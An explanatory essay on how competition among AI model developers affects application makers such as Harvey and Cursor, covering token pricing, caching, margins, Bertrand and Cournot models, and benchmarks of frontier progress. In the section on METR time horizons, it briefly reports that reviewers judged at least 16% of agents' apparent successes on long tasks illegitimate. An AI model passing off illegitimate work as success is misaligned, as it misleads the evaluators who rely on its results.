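# Competition between AI model developers and its effect on the products built on their models

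## The supply chain from model to product, and how model access is sold

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text, code or other output in response to a request. The companies that train them are *model developers*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek sell access to their models, and DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models. Many of the products that lawyers and programmers use come from *application makers*, which write the software around a model and buy the model's output from another company. Harvey, a product for law firms, and Cursor, a code editor, both started out this way.

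Model developers compete hard. Whether that competition helps application makers and their customers depends a good deal on who supplies what to whom, who pays, and what unit the price is based on.

### One request, and who pays whom

Suppose a lawyer uploads a supply contract to Harvey and asks which clauses let the other side end it early. Harvey's own software first splits the question into sub-tasks, picks a model suited to each, and combines the outputs into one answer. In *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (2026), Grupen, who writes for the company, rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 highly for multi-step legal analysis and prefers lighter models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for high-volume work where speed matters.

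A product can send a sub-task to a model through a cloud platform instead of going directly to the model's developer. When Harvey (2025) added Anthropic's and Google's models to the OpenAI models it already had, it accessed Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service, and Gemini through Google's Vertex. Harvey sends a sub-task for Claude to Bedrock, where the model runs, and Bedrock returns the output.

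Money goes in the other direction. The law firm pays Harvey, and Harvey pays Amazon, because the cloud company sends the invoice for Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. Amazon settles with Anthropic under whatever contract the two have, and also pays for its own chips, buildings and electricity. Some of the money then comes back to Amazon. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a study by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues of how businesses buy model access, reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and that Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's chips and computers.

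Cursor's editor sends a programmer's question, along with recently viewed files, the conversation so far and relevant pieces of code, to Cursor's servers, which run mainly on AWS. The servers then send the request to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Requests for models that Cursor built itself go to specialist hosting companies, which are Fireworks, Baseten and Together, according to Cursor's security page, *安全*. Customers can use their own OpenAI accounts, but their requests still pass through Cursor's servers because Cursor assembles the final prompt there, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

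Cursor's payments are more complicated than Harvey's. According to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, a subscription includes some usage of Cursor's own models, but customers pay extra for Claude, GPT and Gemini, at the developer's list price, from prepaid credit. If customers connect their own account with a developer, the developer bills them directly and Cursor may earn nothing on the request. On team plans, Cursor still charges them $0.25 per million tokens for some models, according to its *Usage and limits* page. (A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word.) Other editors add a margin to the developer's price. Zed, a rival, charges $17.60 for one type of Claude usage that costs $16.00 from Anthropic.

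A small application maker may not want separate accounts and code for half a dozen suppliers. It can instead use an *aggregator*, a service that gives access to many developers' models through one API, the interface through which an application sends requests to a model and is billed for them. The leading aggregator, OpenRouter, charges each supplier's price without a markup and makes its money from a 5.5% fee on credit purchases, so $100 of model use costs $105.50. If one supplier returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to the next. The user pays the application maker, which pays OpenRouter, which pays whoever ran the model.

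### The layers, and the companies that sit in several of them

Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, count five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) uses nearly the same list. For anyone buying model access, the model layer needs a finer division, because training a model and running it are separate businesses. Running a trained model is called *inference*, and Demirer and colleagues accordingly separate the companies that train models from inference providers and aggregators. Leaving out data tools, which application makers seldom buy from directly when they rent a model, the chain looks like this:

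| Layer | What it supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia, AMD |
| Cloud | Data centres and computing capacity for rent | AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud |
| Model developers | Trained models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek |
| Inference providers | Output from models they run | Together AI, Fireworks, Groq, the large clouds |
| Aggregators | One API for many models | OpenRouter |
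| Application makers | Finished products | Harvey, Cursor, Zed |
| Users | Payment | Law firms, programmers |

Several companies appear in more than one row, and some would fit in nearly all of them. Frost and colleagues find Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in most or all of their five layers, along with China's Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud services, trains the Qwen models and designs chips to run them. The count includes layers where a company builds only for its own use, so it is somewhat generous. Even so, the large listed American firms have expanded, from two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s to three to four now.

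OpenAI and Anthropic cover less of the supply chain. They sell little computing capacity to outsiders, though both are building up their own through partnerships. Both also sell applications, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list includes a model for legal work, the field Harvey serves. Application makers can also combine with model developers. On 14 August 2026 Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, which owns the Grok models and a very large stock of AI chips, had completed its purchase of the company. Cursor, which buys model access from Anthropic and OpenAI, now belongs to one of their competitors.

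Users' payments ultimately have to fund all of these layers. The investor Andrew Ng, in *The Falling Cost of Building AI Applications*, argues that applications must eventually bring in more revenue than everything beneath them, or application makers could not afford to pay their suppliers. This seems right in the long run, though investors can cover a shortfall for years. But *independent* application makers won't necessarily collect that revenue, because model developers sell applications too, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT subscriptions.

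### Closed and open-weight models

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters or *weights*, until the model's output is good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a *closed* model shares the weights with only a few chosen partners, while the developer of an *open-weight* model publishes them. Demirer and colleagues call open-weight models "open-source". Meta published the weights of its Llama models, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish theirs, and OpenAI released an open-weight model in the summer of 2025.

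Closed models can have several sellers. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For a time, Microsoft was the only one of the three big clouds to offer OpenAI's models. OpenAI now also sells through Amazon's Bedrock, where Amazon bills customers and the price may differ from OpenAI's own. But each seller needs the developer's permission. Amazon and Google can set their own prices for Claude on the services they operate, but they can't keep selling it if Anthropic withdraws, and presumably they won't sell it for long below what they owe Anthropic. A fourth cloud would therefore make access more convenient for buyers without adding much to their bargaining power.

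An inference provider can download an open-weight model, run it on its own or rented machines and sell access without asking the developer. A competitor can offer the identical model the next day. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, with most of the newcomers serving open models. They found that more than 20 providers sold some of the same models. Because the product is the same, these companies compete on price, speed, maximum input length and uptime. Cerebras and Groq compete mainly on speed. A large enough buyer can also run the model itself.

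Open weights also let a company *fine-tune* a model, that is, train it further on examples from its own field, and then use or sell the result. Even so, open models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30% in the period Demirer and colleagues studied, so most of the usage there went to models whose supply a single company controls.

### How sellers meter use

Developers and inference providers charge by the token, usually quoting a price per million tokens. Anthropic estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens. The rate depends on how the token is used, such as whether it is input or output.

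*Input* tokens are everything the application sends, including the user's question, the application maker's instructions, attached documents and the conversation so far. *Output* tokens are what the model generates, and they cost several times more because a model can process a prompt in a single pass but has to generate its answer step by step. Many models also produce *reasoning* tokens, intermediate working that comes before the answer and is billed even though the user may never see it. A reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of a 300-token answer that takes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, for which OpenAI bills about 3,300 output tokens, eleven times the number in the visible answer.

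The fourth kind, *cached* tokens, matters most for long jobs. Applications typically resend the whole conversation with every request, so in a fifty-step task the model receives the opening instructions fifty times. Sellers therefore offer to store text the model has already processed and charge much less when it is sent again. Storage costs extra, so caching saves money only if the text is reused enough. Suppose processing a text without a cache costs 1 each time. With Anthropic's five-minute cache, the first pass costs 1.25 and each later pass costs 0.1 on most models, so two passes cost 1.35 instead of 2. With the one-hour cache, the first pass costs 2, so two passes cost 2.1, slightly more than without a cache. It saves money from the third pass on (2.2 instead of 3).

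Anthropic publishes an example bill for an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5, using 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The input costs $0.20, the output $0.30, and running the session on Anthropic's machines $0.08, for a total of $0.58. Output makes up under a quarter of the tokens but more than half of the bill. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total drops to about $0.43, and output accounts for 70% of it. The example leaves out the surcharge for storing text in the cache, which would be small. Two application makers that use the same number of tokens on the same model can therefore face quite different bills, depending on how much of their input repeats and how much the model writes.

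People who use the finished product mostly don't see any of this. Many pay a flat subscription, and the seller bears the risk of heavy use. Sellers limit that risk by capping the usage a subscription includes. OpenAI puts five-hour and weekly limits on the usage included in ChatGPT plans, and prices API use separately. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, comes with an allowance of credits worth one cent each. Beyond the allowance, customers pay per-token rates, according to GitHub's *How model pricing works*. Cursor's weekly pool of included usage works similarly. These plans are hybrids, with a flat price up to a point and metered charges after it. Customers feel a change in model prices more directly when a product is closer to pure metering.

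### Costs, margins and what the customer gains

Three terms from economics help explain who gains when a model gets cheaper. *Marginal cost* is the cost of supplying one more unit, which here means serving one more customer for a month. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, including model fees. *Consumer surplus* is the maximum customers would be willing to pay minus what they do pay.

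A hypothetical tool that checks tenancy agreements for small landlords costs $50 a month. An ordinary subscriber costs the seller $12 a month in model fees and $3 in hosting, card charges and support. A heavy subscriber, who feeds the tool documents all day, costs the seller $60 in model fees. The ordinary subscriber would have paid up to $80 for it, and the heavy one up to $120.

| Per month | Ordinary subscriber | Heavy subscriber |
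|---|---|---|
| Price | $50 | $50 |
| Model fees | $12 | $60 |
| Other direct costs | $3 | $3 |
| Marginal cost | $15 | $63 |
| Left for the application maker | $35 | −$13 |
| Consumer surplus | $30 | $70 |

The maker has a gross margin of 70% on an ordinary subscriber ($35 out of $50). It loses money on a heavy subscriber, who gets the most out of the product. With nine ordinary subscribers for every heavy one, the overall gross margin is about 60%. The maker still has to pay for salaries, office rent and advertising out of that, because gross margin subtracts only the direct costs of serving a customer.

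Older kinds of software cost almost nothing to supply to one more customer. A product built on a model has a larger marginal cost, most of which is the price a supplier charges for using the model. The model's developer spends heavily on training before it sells anything, then bears a much smaller cost for each request it answers. What it charges above that smaller cost goes toward training and profit, but the whole charge is a cost to the maker of the landlords' tool.

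If competition among developers halves the model fees, the maker's cost for an ordinary subscriber falls from $15 to $9. If the price stays at $50, the maker keeps the extra $6 and its gross margin on that subscriber rises to 82%. If rival tools force the price down to $44, the maker still has $35 left and the landlord's surplus rises from $30 to $36.

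## The claim that rivalry between model developers benefits application makers

In the example of the landlords' tool, lower model fees benefited either the maker or its customers. Many people in the AI industry expect this to happen on a much larger scale. They argue that competition makes developers keep improving their models and lowering prices, so most of the value goes to application makers and their customers.

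### Where the claim comes from

Andrew Ng made the claim in *The Falling Cost of Building AI Applications*, a newsletter piece from December 2024. He wrote that because developers had spent billions of dollars on training, anyone could now build on their models for very little money. He called the model layer "hyper-competitive" and thought that moving an application to another model might require changing only a few lines of code. Ng had spent about a day and a half over Thanksgiving building prototypes, for which OpenAI charged him about $3 in API calls. His investment firm, AI Fund, budgeted $55,000 to reach a working prototype.

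Ng has a stake in the claim because AI Fund invests mainly in application companies and he sits on the board of Amazon, which sells access to models from several developers. He mentions both in the letter. A bigger problem is that if an application maker can build a prototype for $55,000, its competitors can do so for roughly the same amount, and Ng doesn't discuss how this affects the application maker's profits.

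Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a more guarded version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in late 2025. He said that if a developer charges too much, companies that build tools on its model will switch to another. As long as several models compete and open-weight models hold prices down, "there is enough room here to go build value on top of models." He said this would not hold if one model were far better than all the others. Nadella also thought developers might suffer a "winner's curse", doing all the hard and expensive work on a model that would become a commodity once someone copied it. Microsoft sells applications and cloud computing and trains its own models, so it could do well under several outcomes.

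The slogan people most often attach to the claim, "we have no moat", comes from a leaked Google memo. A moat, in investors' language, is whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer who had published the memo inside the company in April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) printed the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it.

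Sernau's argument was about open-weight models. Someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in early March, and within weeks outsiders were improving it fast enough to alarm him. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters, so a hobbyist could fine-tune a model on a laptop in an evening. Sernau wrote that these outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He expected customers to stop paying for restricted models once free ones were about as good.

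The memo supports the claim less than its fame suggests. It is about the profits of Google and OpenAI, with very little on those of application makers. Meta's licence prohibited commercial use of LLaMA, so companies couldn't lawfully have built products on the leaked weights. Sernau also wanted Google to publish its models and own the platform that everyone else builds on, as it had done with Android and Chrome. That would have given application makers a cheap model but also made them newly dependent on Google.

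The claim rests on an older idea about *complements*, which are products that people buy together, such as flights and hotel rooms. The programmer Joel Spolsky explained it in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go there, and hotels can raise their prices. A company therefore wants its complements to be as cheap as possible, and they are cheapest when many sellers offer the same thing at what Spolsky called the "commodity price". Strictly speaking, model access is a component of Harvey's product, not a complement to it, because law firms don't buy it separately. The same logic applies, however, because a cheaper component also makes the product cheaper to supply.

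Spolsky's main example is the personal computer. Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM non-exclusively, then to IBM's imitators. Computers became cheap and interchangeable, people bought more of them, and each one needed Microsoft's software. The manufacturers also bought cheap, interchangeable parts from competing suppliers, yet they earned very little because their own machines were interchangeable too.

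The essay *Laws of Tech* suggests that Spolsky probably got the idea from Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's 1999 book *Information Rules*. The essay describes a general pattern in which profit collects in the layer that keeps its market power while the layers around it compete. The iPhone is an unfavorable example for application makers, because people buy the phone for its apps, but Apple became one of the most valuable companies in the world and most app developers did not.

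### The claim as five premises

For application makers to gain from developers' rivalry, five things have to be true, at least to some degree:

1. Several developers improve their models fast, and none stays ahead for long.
2. Their rivalry lowers the *price per capability*, which is the lowest price at which an application maker can buy a fixed level of model performance.
3. Application makers can change models.
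4. Application makers keep some of the gain instead of passing it all on to their customers.
5. Developers neither take over the application makers' markets nor withhold supply.

Ng asserts the first and third premises outright, and Sernau's memo is about the first two. The fourth and fifth get much less attention, although the claim also depends on them. If the first three hold but the fourth fails, models get cheaper, but product prices fall by the same amount and application makers are no better off. If the fifth fails, a developer can sell its own version of the application maker's product, or keep its best model for its own use.

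Users don't need the fourth premise to hold, and they pay less if it fails. A developer that copies one product may ruin that product's maker while the rest of the industry does well, and users may like the copy. The OECD lists fewer conditions for users to benefit in the long run, namely limited gatekeeping, low switching costs and no exclusionary behavior, which are close to the third and fifth premises. The main danger for users seems to be that rivalry between developers stops or gets blocked, whereas an application maker can also lose out while developers are competing hard.

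Some writers accept the first part of the argument but expect the gains to go elsewhere. In Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo describe developers as squeezed between customers who can leave instantly and suppliers who each have a monopoly. They expect value to go to hardware makers and to "the implementation layer, where models are put to work". That layer includes application makers, but presumably also consultants and the customers' own staff, so the prediction doesn't settle how well independent application makers will do.

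### Bertrand competition

The second premise rests on an economic theory named after the 19th-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose two developers sell identical model access, which costs each of them $20 a unit to supply. Both charge $60, and each sells ten units for a profit of $400. If one cuts its price to $59, all the buyers move to it, and it sells twenty units for a profit of $780. The other now sells nothing, so it cuts its price to $58. Each has a reason to undercut the other until the price reaches $20, below which they would sell at a loss.

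The price falls to marginal cost. Economists call this result a paradox because two sellers are enough to produce it, yet most real markets with two sellers don't look like this. They differ because they usually fail to meet one of the conditions: the goods differ, one seller has lower costs, buyers find it hard to switch, or the sellers learn not to undercut each other.

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the sale of model access comes unusually close to meeting the conditions. At least three developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have stayed at the frontier with models that perform much alike, and buyers can see this from hundreds of benchmarks. Techniques spread quickly, so the developers spend similar amounts to reach a given quality. They can serve customers anywhere, whereas railroads often had a local monopoly. They can change prices at any time, and a tacit agreement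 to keep prices high would probably fail because developers just behind the frontier would undercut it. Routing software also makes it easy to send requests to a different provider.

Price competition eliminates profit only if the developers have the same costs. If one developer's cost were $20 a unit and the other's $30, the price would fall to just below $30, and the lower-cost developer would take the whole market and earn nearly $10 a unit. So a developer with better chips or more efficient software can earn a steady profit even if its model is no better than anyone else's.

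The market for running open-weight models is probably the closest real match to Bertrand's assumptions. In the 2024 letter *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, Ng pointed out that inference providers don't have to recover the cost of developing the model, which makes it easier for them to undercut each other.

Developers have to recover the cost of training their models, and a price equal to marginal cost leaves nothing for that. This is a problem for the claim that rivalry benefits application makers. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that the industry will invest $4–8 trillion in infrastructure by the early 2030s. They calculate that, at a net margin of 5%, recovering that money over five years would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of today's world GDP.

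Developers in that position would have to find profits elsewhere or leave the market. Narayanan and Kapur expect them to move into applications and into services that customers find hard to leave. The premises are therefore in tension, because the more rivalry lowers model prices, the more reason developers have to enter the application makers' markets.

Narayanan and Kapur also looked at six earlier industries that needed heavy investment in infrastructure. The fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s ended with crashing prices and a loss of about $2 trillion in market value, and much of the benefit went to the internet companies that used the cables. Airlines typically earn net margins of 2–4%, while their customers get cheap travel. Cloud computing and advanced chip manufacturing were exceptions, because cloud providers made it hard for customers to leave and the Taiwanese company TSMC came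 close to a monopoly on advanced ch
 manufacturing. Narayanan and Kapur's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar, however, thinks regulation was the main reason railroad, electricity and telecom companies didn't capture more of the value, and model developers face little price regulation.

### Differentiated models and scarce capacity

Patel published the Google memo but disagreed with it, and three years later he helped write one of the fullest arguments against the Bertrand view. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argue that rivals won't compete away developers' profits, for two reasons. They think the best models are noticeably better than open-weight ones at real office work, whatever the benchmarks show, so a cheap model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 puts little pressure on the price of Claude Opus. They also think a shortage of computing capacity prevents any single developer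 from serving the whole market.

Limited capacity undermines Bertrand's argument even when models are identical. In the earlier example, two developers each sell ten units at $60. If neither has the chips to supply an eleventh, a developer that cuts its price to $59 attracts more customers but can't serve them. It still sells ten units and earns $10 less. Both developers are better off staying at $60, so they don't need to collude to keep the price there.

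Chip scarcity can also widen the price gap between good and mediocre models. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast explains this with the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to two goods makes the better one relatively cheaper. Suppose a strong model needs one hour on a chip to finish a job and a weaker one needs two. The strong model saves the customer an hour of chip rental, so its developer can charge up to $2 extra if chips rent for $2 an hour and up to $20 extra if they rent for $20.

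Profit margins are the best evidence for this side. If developers sold at marginal cost, they would have almost no gross margin. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026. Patel had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it was already above 60% by the end of 2025, so the two estimates don't fit together well. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites more recent figures, based on readings of Anthropic's share prospectus, that put the company's gross margin between 65% and 85%, depending on where one counts payments to cloud partners and the cost of serving free users.

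Customers also pay different prices for models that are supposedly interchangeable. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic charged nearly double what OpenAI did throughout the year to September, even though both cut their effective prices in August. Nicolas reports that a token from a closed model cost 6.2 times as much as one from an open-weight model on OpenRouter in October 2026, up from 4.3 times in January. Closed models still accounted for 72% of spending there. Demirer and colleagues find that no single model is best across all uses, so many buyers probably have good reasons for paying more.

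*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, offers less convincing evidence. It compares prices and usage across many models, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concludes that the market "has not yet commoditized". But cheap models are often worse, which alone could explain why they aren't used much more. A better test of how buyers respond to price would be how usage changes when a developer makes the same model cheaper.

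Narayanan and Kapur accept that capacity is tight but think the shortage won't last, because companies are building more data centers and finding ways to run models more efficiently. Nishball and colleagues expect demand to exceed supply for the foreseeable future. There have been signs of change since they wrote. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released competitive models at low prices within eight days in mid-2026. Much of this disagreement is about timing, and both sides could be right about different years.

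They could both be right, because the second premise only requires a given level of performance to get cheaper, not prices to fall all the way to cost. Anthropic charged a third as much for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 as for the previous Opus models, and Nishball and colleagues think its margin on Opus rose anyway, because the cost of running the model had fallen even faster. Similarly, Nicolas argues that the premium for closed models never stays with one model for long, because by the time open-weight models catch up, Anthropic or OpenAI has released something better. An application maker that can manage with last year's performance may therefore face something like a commodity market, while one that always needs the best model pays whatever the leader charges.

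### One product in four kinds of market

A simple example shows who benefits if model access gets cheap. An application maker sells a product that uses one unit of model access per sale. At a price of P dollars, customers buy Q = 100 − P units, so nobody buys at $100 and each $1 cut in price sells one more unit. The developer spends $20 to supply each unit of access and charges the application maker w dollars for it. The application maker has no other costs.

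With one developer and one application maker, the application maker earns P − w on each sale and sells 100 − P units, so its profit is (P − w)(100 − P). Profit is zero when P equals w, because there is no margin, and when P is $100, because there are no sales. Profit is highest halfway between those prices, at P = (100 + w)/2, where the application maker sells (100 − w)/2 units.

The developer takes this into account when it sets w. Its profit is (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is zero at $20 and at $100 and highest halfway between, at $60. The product then costs (100 + 60)/2 = $80, and 20 people buy it. The developer earns $40 × 20 = $800, and the application maker earns $20 × 20 = $400. The buyers would have paid between $80 and almost $100, so they gain $10 on average, or $200 in total.

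The two developers with limited capacity also charged $60. An application maker whose two suppliers are both sold out can pay as much as it would with only one.

When rival developers supply one application maker, Bertrand competition lowers the model price to $20. The application maker now charges (100 + 20)/2 = $60 and sells 40 units. It earns $40 on each, or $1,600 in total. The developers only cover their costs, and buyers gain $20 on average, or $800 in total.

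**One developer and rival application makers.** If the application makers sell identical products, they undercut each other until the product's price equals w, the price they pay for the model. Customers therefore pay the developer's price, and the developer's profit is (w − 20)(100 − w). The developer again earns the most by charging $60, but it now sells 40 units instead of 20. It earns $1,600, the application makers earn nothing, and users gain $800.

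With rivalry at both levels, the model and the product each cost $20. Eighty people buy the product and gain an average of $40, for a total of $3,200.

| Market | Model price | Product price | Units sold | Developers' profit | Application makers' profit | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, one application maker | $60 | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 | $200 |
| Rival developers, one application maker | $20 | $60 | 40 | $0 | $1,600 | $800 |
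| One developer, rival application makers | $60 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $0 | $800 |
| Rivalry at both levels | $20 | $20 | 80 | $0 | $0 | $3,200 |

The outcome with one developer and one application maker is bad for everybody. If the two merged, the combined company would have a cost of $20, charge $60 and earn $1,600, which is $400 more than they earn separately. Users would gain $800 instead of $200. Economists call the problem *double marginalization*, or the double markup, because the developer adds $40 to its cost and the application maker then adds another $20.

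Neither company considers how its markup affects the other. Suppose the application maker considers cutting its price from $80 to $79. It would lose a dollar on each of its 20 existing sales and earn $19 on one new sale, so it decides against the cut. But the new sale would also have earned the developer $40. If the developer instead charged $20 per unit plus a fixed fee between $800 and $1,200, the application maker would lower its price to $60 and both would earn more than before. Ordinary per-token pricing doesn't include a fixed fee.

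Rivalry between developers removes one of the two markups, but how much application makers gain depends on the competition they face themselves. A single application maker's profit rises from $400 to $1,600, while rival application makers earn zero profit both before and after. Users gain $600 in the first case and $2,400 in the second, so they do best in the market where application makers earn nothing. Application makers benefit from cheap models only if they have some market power, meaning that they can charge more than their costs without losing their customers to a competitor.

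The high revenue Ng expects from applications doesn't show that their makers have such power. In the example, customers pay application makers $2,400 whether there is a single developer or a single application maker. When there is a single developer, the application makers hand all of it to the developer. When there is a single application maker, it keeps $1,600.

Falling model prices don't prove that developers are competing, either. If the cost of supplying a unit dropped from $20 to $10, a single developer facing a single application maker would lower its price from $60 to $55 even without rivals, because its most profitable price is halfway between its cost and $100. Rival developers would lower theirs from $20 to $10. Distinguishing rivalry from technical progress therefore requires comparing prices with costs.

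The example also shows a motive for developers that people who cite Spolsky on behalf of application makers tend to leave out. A single developer earns $800 when it sells to one application maker and $1,600 when it sells to many interchangeable ones. Developers therefore have as much reason to want cheap, interchangeable applications as application makers have to want models like that. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds an exception when application makers also pay the developer to fine-tune models on their data. When price competition gets tougher, application makers use less data for fine-tuning, and the developer loses revenue from both fine-tuning and ordinary use. The developer's profit can then fall if application makers are already competing hard on quality. Tougher competition on quality always raises the developer's profit.

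Most markets lie between a single seller and perfect rivalry. In a model from the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each application maker chooses how much to sell while taking the others' sales as given. A single developer still charges $60 in this version, and rival developers charge $20.

| Number of application makers | Profit of each with one developer | Profit of each with rival developers | Gain to each from developers' rivalry | Gain to all of them together |
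|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $1,600 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 4 | $64 | $256 | $192 | $768 |
| 9 | $16 | $64 | $48 | $432 |

Each application maker's profit quadruples in every row, but the starting profit shrinks as the number of application makers grows. With nine of them, the group gains a little over a third as much as a single application maker would, and each company gains only 4% as much. If $55,000 really is enough for a working prototype, there may be more than nine competitors, unless an application maker has something that newcomers can't easily copy.

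## How fast models improve and how long a lead lasts

The premise that several developers improve their models fast, and that none stays ahead for long, combines three things that people often confuse: how quickly the best available model (the *frontier*) improves, how large the gap is between the leading developers, and how long it takes an open-weight model to do what a closed model already could.

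The speed at which models improve and the length of a developer's lead can change independently. If a single developer pulled far ahead, the best models would be improving quickly, but application makers could buy the best one from only that developer. If no developer improved its models, the gap between developers would be small, but nobody's product would get better.

### Turnover among the models people use

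The most detailed record of which models application makers use comes from Demirer and colleagues. They copied prices and usage figures from OpenRouter's public pages, partly through the Internet Archive. The prices start in July 2023, but usage was too low to analyze before January 2025, so the OpenRouter usage findings cover only 2025. They also had daily usage by each customer of Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for renting models, from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third works at Amazon and Boston University. Microsoft and Amazon both sell access to models.

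OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them start-ups, and nearly half of recent tokens went to programming. OpenRouter is also small, with just under 1% of the market for inference according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Azure's customers are probably more established companies, but the only widely used models they could buy there at the time were OpenAI's, so the Azure data is of little use for studying rivalry between developers. Demirer and two of the original co-authors published a revised version of their paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, which uses the OpenRouter data and again reports frequent turnover among the leading models and developers.

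Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranks them by ability on an index that combines eight *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions or tasks). On this index, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each led for about a year. Other companies began to take the lead around April 2024, first Anthropic with Claude 3.5 and then Google with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the lead has changed every few months since.

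Usage on OpenRouter shifted quickly in 2025 too. The ten most-used models in December accounted for about 60% of tokens, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic had half of usage early in the year, and Google had just over 40% by midyear. Then xAI, the developer of Grok, took a large share from both with a coding model it released in late August.

Counting models overstates how often customers change supplier. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, as each came out, but Anthropic made all of them. Demirer and colleagues also find almost no new companies offering closed models. The number on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number of open-weight developers grew to 75. So the lead passes among a small group of companies. Ten sellers are plenty for price competition, but if a few of the strongest merged or gave up, there might be no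 company ready to replace them.

### The speed of the frontier

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen the most in the past year. The index, introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), tests AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

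Most benchmarks stop being useful for measuring progress within a few years, because the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) addresses this with a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024.

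Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* accounts for this by repeating its analysis with straight lines between record-setting models, and its conclusions stay the same.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then estimates each agent's horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, which an agent typically finishes several times faster.

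The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's current fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days). At that rate, the time horizon grows sevenfold per year, compared with a little over threefold on the older trend.

The newest time-horizon measurements are weak. METR considers those above 16 hours unreliable, and it timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. On such long tasks, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. METR has published no time horizon for some newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting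 harder to measure.

Progress appears to have accelerated further this year. In *pretraining*, a model first learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did between 2022 and that month. But the data cover only one company's models, tested on its own code, and the steeper trend can only be based on a few of them.

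Loss also doesn't reflect *reinforcement learning*, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An application maker would have noticed a very large improvement that didn't show up in the loss figures.

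These measures all have different problems, but they all show that the best models are improving fast, though the exact rate is much less certain.

### The gap between the leading developers

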